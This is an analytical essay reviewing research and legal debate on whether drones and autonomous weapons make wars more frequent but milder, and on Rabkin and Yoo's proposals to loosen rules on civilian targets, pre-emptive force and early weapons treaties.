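In his review of Lin-Greenberg's book, Amer Alnajar sums up its thesis as "more but milder conflicts". In one of the book's surveys, officers were five times more likely to shoot down an Iranian-made drone than an equally threatening crewed aircraft. Alnajar points out that Lin-Greenberg concedes that drones reduce the bargaining range, and that he never says whether more but milder conflicts would mean more or less violence in total. Lin-Greenberg also says that his findings don't mean drones prevent war.

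His systematic case studies stop in May 2022, but later events fit both halves of the thesis. During 2025 Russia repeatedly flew drones into NATO territory, and NATO countries usually tried to shoot them down. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them without firing, MIT News reports. Neither the drone flights nor the jet incursion led to war.

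India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought South Asia's first open drone battle over four days in May 2025, according to Frontier India's *The Drone*. Drones may have let the two countries fight briefly and stop, or the countries might have avoided the fight altogether without them. We can't tell which from this episode, because they also used missiles and crewed aircraft.

The war in Ukraine challenges the view that cheap precision keeps wars small. Russia launched 810 drones there in a single night in September 2025, and its drones have hit power plants, hospitals and apartment blocks. These attacks resemble what Gartzke predicted for civilians, but they don't cleanly test his explanation, because he expected them once soldiers had left the battlefield, and very large numbers of soldiers are still fighting in Ukraine. Berdal (2026), in *The democratisation and diversification of war*,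 instead links the wider spread of war to the interaction between new technology, including drones, and a decline in states' self-restraint. If he is right, the same drones could do less damage when states showed more restraint.

There is also some evidence against the hope that the two sides will learn from fighting and settle. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) finds that in civil wars since 1946, fighting was about as likely to intensify the following year as to die down. If each year of fighting steadily brought the two sides' expectations together, one might expect it to die down more often. But this is only weak evidence about a single limited strike between states, because rebels and governments have severe commitment problems and yearly death counts are a crude measure of what anyone has learned.

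Most of this research is about remotely piloted drones. The effect of greater autonomy is much less clear, and Lin-Greenberg leaves the question open. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that the speed of autonomous weapons could lead to escalation as easily as de-escalation. The closest experimental evidence concerns an extreme case, threats to hand nuclear launches over to an automated system. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports three studies of such threats, one of them with British members of parliament. The results were inconsistent, but each study gave at least some evidence that automation helps a state coerce its opponent.

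One possible reason is that automation makes the outcome less certain, which makes backing down look safer. If so, the threat works in nearly the opposite way to Yoo's drone strike, because the opponent gives in out of fear that nobody will be able to stop the machine and learns nothing about the other side's strength. A government might win some disputes this way, but each attempt would carry a small chance of nuclear war.

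### What evidence would decide it

Counts of drone incidents leave out the quarrels in which nobody used force, so they can't settle whether drones make war less likely. A better study would follow pairs of rival states for years, recording threats, strikes, invasions, settlements and deaths, and compare rivals that acquired drones with similar rivals that didn't. The main obstacle is that states that expect to fight are more likely to buy drones. Researchers might get round this by using export decisions, if a supplier turned some buyers down for reasons unrelated to their quarrels.

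Yoo's argument about information also needs evidence of what leaders believed. The most useful case would be a government that refused some terms, accepted them after a limited strike, and left records showing that it had changed its mind about the attacker's strength or resolve. If it gave in because the strike had destroyed something it couldn't do without, the strike worked through force rather than by conveying information.

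It also matters whose beliefs change. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) presents a model in which a confrontation is more likely to end before disaster if each side judges more accurately what winning would be worth to it. The opponents exchange no information. A government could get this benefit by soberly estimating what a war would do to its economy, and a drone strike would add little.

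Yoo's and Gartzke's arguments both predict more small strikes. Yoo's also predicts fewer invasions and fewer deaths overall, while Gartzke's predicts longer disputes and more attacks on civilians. The best-documented change so far is that states with drones use force in more situations. Both of them expected that, so it doesn't favor either argument. Total deaths would be the most informative figure.

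## The legal dispute over targets, self-defence and autonomous weapons

If limited force can help states settle their quarrels, the law should arguably allow it. In *Striking Power*, Rabkin and Yoo want states to be free to attack some civilian property, to use force before an opponent's attack is imminent, and to develop new weapons without early treaties that restrict them. Yoo is also enthusiastic about new weapons in his article, but that does not mean he makes the book's detailed legal proposals there.

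The reviews discussed here are also about the book, and the New York lawyer Vincent Vitkowsky wrote two of them. Vitkowsky (2017) set out the book's most radical claims in *Will Emerging Weapons Change the Law of War?*, a piece for Lawfare. His warmer review, *Cyber, Robotic, and Space Weapons in International Conflict*, was for the Federalist Society, whose practice group on international and national security law he chaired. He thought the book "fine and serious", so his objections are those of a sympathetic reader. Antonio Perez, a law professor at the Catholic University of America, was more sceptical. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bots*, Perez (2019) concluded that the book's argument should not yet guide policy.

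### Attacks on civilian property

The rule of distinction protects civilian buildings as well as civilians. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. A power station that supplies only homes does not qualify, though it may if it also supplies an air base.

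Rabkin and Yoo would drop the requirement that a target have a military use. They think a state should attack civilian infrastructure instead of a military base if that takes less force and carries less risk of death and destruction. They would still forbid attacks on civilians themselves and, according to the Federalist Society review, would allow only non-lethal force against civilian targets. They would also loosen the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. They would make an attack unlawful only if its harm to civilians significantly outweighed the benefit of ending the conflict sooner and with less destruction.

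Rabkin and Yoo argue that states already put pressure on enemies through civilian targets without admitting it. In 1999 NATO bombed power stations, bridges and broadcasting towers in Serbia and Kosovo, and in the book's words "military lawyers have turned somersaults" to justify the strikes. Rabkin and Yoo would prefer governments to state this purpose openly. They add that the law already accepts economic pressure on civilians, since states impose embargoes and the UN Charter lets the Security Council order sanctions.

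The comparison with sanctions is the best part of Rabkin and Yoo's case. A long embargo can kill more people than a short blackout, so it seems odd that the law is more tolerant of the embargo. But a state that wrecks a power grid is destroying another country's property, not just withholding its own goods as it would by refusing to trade. Sanctions ordered by the Security Council also need the support of several governments, whereas under Rabkin and Yoo's rule the attacker would decide alone.

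Vitkowsky objects mainly to the book's estimate of the harm. The book describes a city's loss of electricity as an "inconvenience". He replies that dark traffic lights cause accidents, ambulances arrive late and hospital patients die. As he was writing, Texas hospitals were evacuating infants from intensive care before Hurricane Harvey because a power cut could have stopped their respirators. In cyber attacks, malicious software also often spreads beyond its target, as Stuxnet did.

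Suppose a raid on an air base would kill 40 soldiers, and the alternative is to black out a city of a million people for a week. If the blackout causes one extra death for every 25,000 residents, it will also kill 40 people, and they will be civilians. Rabkin and Yoo's test might well forbid the blackout. But the attacker has to apply the test in advance, when it can't know the death toll and has a strong incentive to underestimate it. Under the existing rule, the attacker mostly has to find out what the power station supplies, which is much easier than predicting deaths.

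The new rule would also be available to everyone. Russia could defend its attacks on Ukrainian power plants by claiming that blackouts were less destructive than storming the cities. Rabkin and Yoo could reply that many of those attacks were lethal and so failed their test, but the two sides would then be arguing about how much destruction each course would have caused, whereas today a critic can simply object that a plant had no military use.

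Rabkin and Yoo are especially hostile to Additional Protocol I, which the United States has not ratified. They deny that its targeting rules as a whole have become customary law, the unwritten law that binds states through their accepted practice. But Vitkowsky says that American drone operations already follow the rule against direct attacks on civilian objects. Rabkin and Yoo's proposal would therefore change American practice as well as free the United States from other countries' reading of the law.

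### Force before an armed attack

Rabkin and Yoo also reject the usual reading of the UN Charter's rule on self-defence. They would remove the requirement that an attack be about to happen, which they call "temporal imminence". They think this is most urgent for weapons of mass destruction, because a government that waits until a nuclear attack is imminent may have waited too long. Their model is Stuxnet, which slowed Iran's nuclear programme without directly injuring anyone.

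They also argue that the usual reading doesn't match what powerful states do. The Federalist Society review lists their examples, which include the American blockade during the Cuban Missile Crisis, NATO's intervention in the former Yugoslavia and Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

These cases show that states sometimes use force earlier than the rule allows, but not that other states accept their right to do so. After the Osirak raid, the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel, with the United States voting in favour. Stuxnet is also a weak precedent because it was a secret operation, and no government publicly defended it as lawful or asked other states to recognise a right to carry it out.

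The bargaining theory's account of preventive war gives some support to Rabkin and Yoo's proposal. If sabotage delays a rival's nuclear programme by several years, it postpones the shift in power that makes war attractive and gives the two governments more time to negotiate. This is probably the strongest reason for the proposal.

But legalising such strikes could also worsen the problem. A government that expects to be sabotaged or bombed long before it poses an imminent threat may give up its weapons programme, or it may hide the programme better and work faster. The imminence rule gives a rising state some assurance, however weak, that its growth alone will not make it a lawful target. Rabkin and Yoo would remove that assurance in the cases where both sides have most to fear.

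It is also unclear whether the attacks they favour fall short of war. In the first chapter of the Encounter Books volume, they acknowledge that cyber attacks on critical civilian networks might well count as acts of war and that an armed response would sometimes be appropriate. Yet one of their examples of limited coercion is cutting off a city's electricity. The target of a blackout meant as a warning would still have to decide whether it was the start of an invasion.

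Rabkin and Yoo point out that the United States did not respond with force when China stole its government's personnel records or when North Korea hacked Sony, and that Iran took no overt military action over Stuxnet, which broke its centrifuges. This restraint gives some grounds for optimism, but these incidents were far less provocative than cutting off a capital city's power would be.

The law gives governments little guidance on where the line is. The Tallinn Manual, a non-binding guide to the law of cyber warfare written by experts under NATO's auspices, left open how to treat an attack that crashed a major stock exchange, because the experts doubted that financial loss alone was enough damage. In its manual, the US Defense Department called the rules on cyber operations unsettled and reserved the right to change its interpretation.

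Rabkin and Yoo treat this uncertainty as a reason to avoid premature rules. It also weakens their argument about signals, since a signal works best when both sides know what it means. Vitkowsky warns that signalling leaders intend to be restrained could turn into full-scale conflict. He thinks the book wrongly assumes that a precise strike will have equally precise political effects.

### Whether machines can obey the law of war

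Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, arguing that they could not meet legal standards and would weaken other protections for civilians. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, founded the next year, wants a treaty against weapons that do not allow "meaningful human control". Seventy states, including the United States and Britain, delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2022, but they disagreed about what such control requires.

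Other lawyers would allow autonomous weapons within limits. Crootof (2018) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* that rules written for other things don't always fit these weapons and that states need additional law. *Warfare* (2026) also supports reasonable limits on use rather than a pre-emptive ban, partly because some countries still refuse to support a ban. Yoo's article supports adopting the weapons.

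The article's influence on this debate is hard to measure from its title alone, because a short citation could also refer to the book under its earlier title. Heller cites neither work when he discusses whether autonomous weapons make war easier to start, which is the obvious place for Yoo's argument. To answer the objection that they do, he cites a 2013 essay by Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who say that giving up protection for soldiers and civilians to restrain leaders amounts to holding those people hostage.

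Heller's own defence of autonomous weapons is about the law of war. He argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees clearly and reasons calmly. Real soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and they misjudge people because of stereotypes or pressure from their group. In the abstract of his 2023 article, Heller says it is "only a matter of time" before machines comply with the law better than soldiers do. In the conclusion, he says only that this is difficult to rule out.

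Heller also answers the complaint that nobody would be responsible for a machine's crimes. Suppose an autonomous weapon mistakes police uniforms for army uniforms and kills several police officers. If the programmer knew about the fault, a court could convict the programmer, even if the officer who activated the weapon did not know. If nobody knew, nobody committed a war crime, and Heller points out that the same is true when a soldier fires on an ambulance that he honestly believes is a tank.

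Rabkin and Yoo deal with this problem more briefly, arguing that ordinary command responsibility applies because people decide to deploy the weapon. That isn't quite enough, because command responsibility covers crimes by subordinates, and a machine can't commit a crime. Heller's version works better because he looks for a person who intended the harm or knowingly risked it. Even so, a software fault may affect every copy of a weapon before anyone notices, whereas one soldier's mistake usually doesn't spread to other soldiers.

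Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reject Heller's comparison between soldiers and machines. They argue that the law of war assumes a human who understands what killing means, even if that human often behaves badly. A machine has no such understanding, so in their view it can't take over the decision to kill, however accurate it is.

Schwarz and Renic also argue that lawyers should judge autonomous weapons by what existing systems do, and that these systems often rely on limited or unsuitable data. In the American Project Maven, AI suggests targets and a person approves each one, but that person may have to approve as many as 80 an hour, or one every 45 seconds. At that speed, human supervisors may exercise little of the judgement legally expected of them.

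In his 2025 reply, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller accepts that he may be too optimistic about the technology, but says his argument doesn't depend on machines reaching any fixed standard. He argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it proves that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would. He thinks machines may meet this test fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in a crowded city.

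Marta Bo, another participant in the exchange, objected that there are few good statistics on human targeting errors to compare with those of machines. Heller replied that psychologists have studied how people decide under stress and that armies have data on how accurately soldiers shoot. Both kinds of evidence are useful but indirect, since neither measures how often soldiers choose the wrong target. If the state has to prove that its machine is better, poor data on soldiers should make approval harder.

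Heller also argues that obeying the law usually requires less human insight than critics suppose, because the law of war relies on visible signs. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he intends, and he surrenders by raising his hands or showing a white flag. Heller admits some cases require more judgement, such as deciding whether two boys are carrying toy guns. But he says distinguishing a tank from a pickup truck is a matter of recognising objects, which people often get wrong.

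This is a good answer to critics who think machines could never follow the rules. Yoo's moral challenge is also hard to avoid. If a machine would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would in the same attack, Schwarz and Renic need to explain why the extra deaths from using soldiers are worth accepting. But their point about speed still matters, because an army that makes fewer mistakes per attack can make more overall if it attacks many more targets.

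Heller thinks machines could follow the law because it mostly sorts people and objects into simple categories. This doesn't fit well with Rabkin and Yoo's proposal about civilian property, which would replace one of those categories with a forecast of which attack would end the conflict with the least destruction. A camera can help a machine recognise a tank, but not predict how many hospital patients will die in a blackout or whether the enemy government will give in. Keeping the rule that Rabkin and Yoo want to relax therefore becomes more useful as an army relies more on autonomous weapons.

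Perez doubts that the technology is ready. He accuses Rabkin and Yoo of treating "theoretical possibilities as morally certain outcomes". But in the passage he quotes, they say only that some experts predict autonomous weapons. His criticism better fits their confidence about blackouts.

He prefers the approach of Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Scharre expects people and machines to work together, with people running operations, judging whether the military gain justifies the harm to civilians, and stepping in when circumstances change. He recalls the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 disregarded protocol when a computer wrongly reported an American nuclear attack. Petrov's example shows the value of a person who can refuse, but it is little evidence of how often people at the controls would be right.

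Perez also worries about democracy, because a government that relies on machines and a small technical elite may not need the broad public support for a war that a government dependent on citizen soldiers has to win. His objection is therefore partly constitutional, and better compliance with the law of war would not remove it.

### Whether early rules fail

Rabkin and Yoo oppose early treaties because of the long history of failed bans. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council called for a ban on the crossbow, which could pierce a knight's armour, and the German king Conrad III made using it punishable by death. Armies kept using it because it worked. Attempts to restrict the longbow, early firearms and aerial bombing also failed. In the book, Rabkin and Yoo acknowledge relatively successful bans on chemical weapons and agreed limits on nuclear ones, but conclude that states should generally wait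 to make treaties about a weapon until they have used it and understand its effects.

Some early bans have worked better than this history suggests. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited nuclear weapons in orbit before any state had stationed them there. In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before armies had widely adopted them. These weapons were easier to give up than crossbows or bombers, because armies had other ways to achieve the same results. The success of a ban may therefore depend more on the weapon's military value than on when the ban is made.

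Rabkin and Yoo themselves support one early ban. According to the Federalist Society review, they propose a narrow international prohibition on space weapons designed to hit targets on the ground, and they want states to limit anti-satellite weapons voluntarily. They fear that such weapons could upset the nuclear balance. This is a sensible exception, but it means they don't object to early rules in principle, so they have to show that autonomous and cyber weapons are less likely to start a war by accident.

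Kenneth Anderson (2017) asked why governments were in such a hurry to regulate autonomous weapons, which he called merely hypothetical, when they showed little interest in a treaty on cyber weapons, which already existed and were spreading. The comparison exposed an inconsistency, but it is less persuasive now. According to Heller, by 2023 armed forces had carried out attacks in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh using weapons with a fully autonomous mode, although it is not always clear whether that mode was on. In his 2025 reply, he adds that Ukraine was using some autonomous weapons to directly replace soldiers.

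Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty they had used to ban blinding lasers. They set up a formal expert group in 2016, and it first met in 2017. They have long disagreed about whether any new rules should be legally binding, and the United States has generally preferred non-binding commitments.

The length of these talks supports Rabkin and Yoo's prediction that states would be slow to accept limits on weapons whose effects they didn't yet understand. It doesn't show that an early treaty would have failed, because governments never adopted one. The slow progress is also partly a result of the policy Rabkin and Yoo recommend, since some governments held out to keep their options open.

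The Geneva talks are also no longer very early regulation. Rabkin and Yoo wanted lawmakers to wait until there was experience of using the weapons, and the war in Ukraine is now providing it. Their historical argument is still a reason to think a total ban might not last, but it is a weaker objection to rules on where armies may use autonomous weapons or how thoroughly they must test them.
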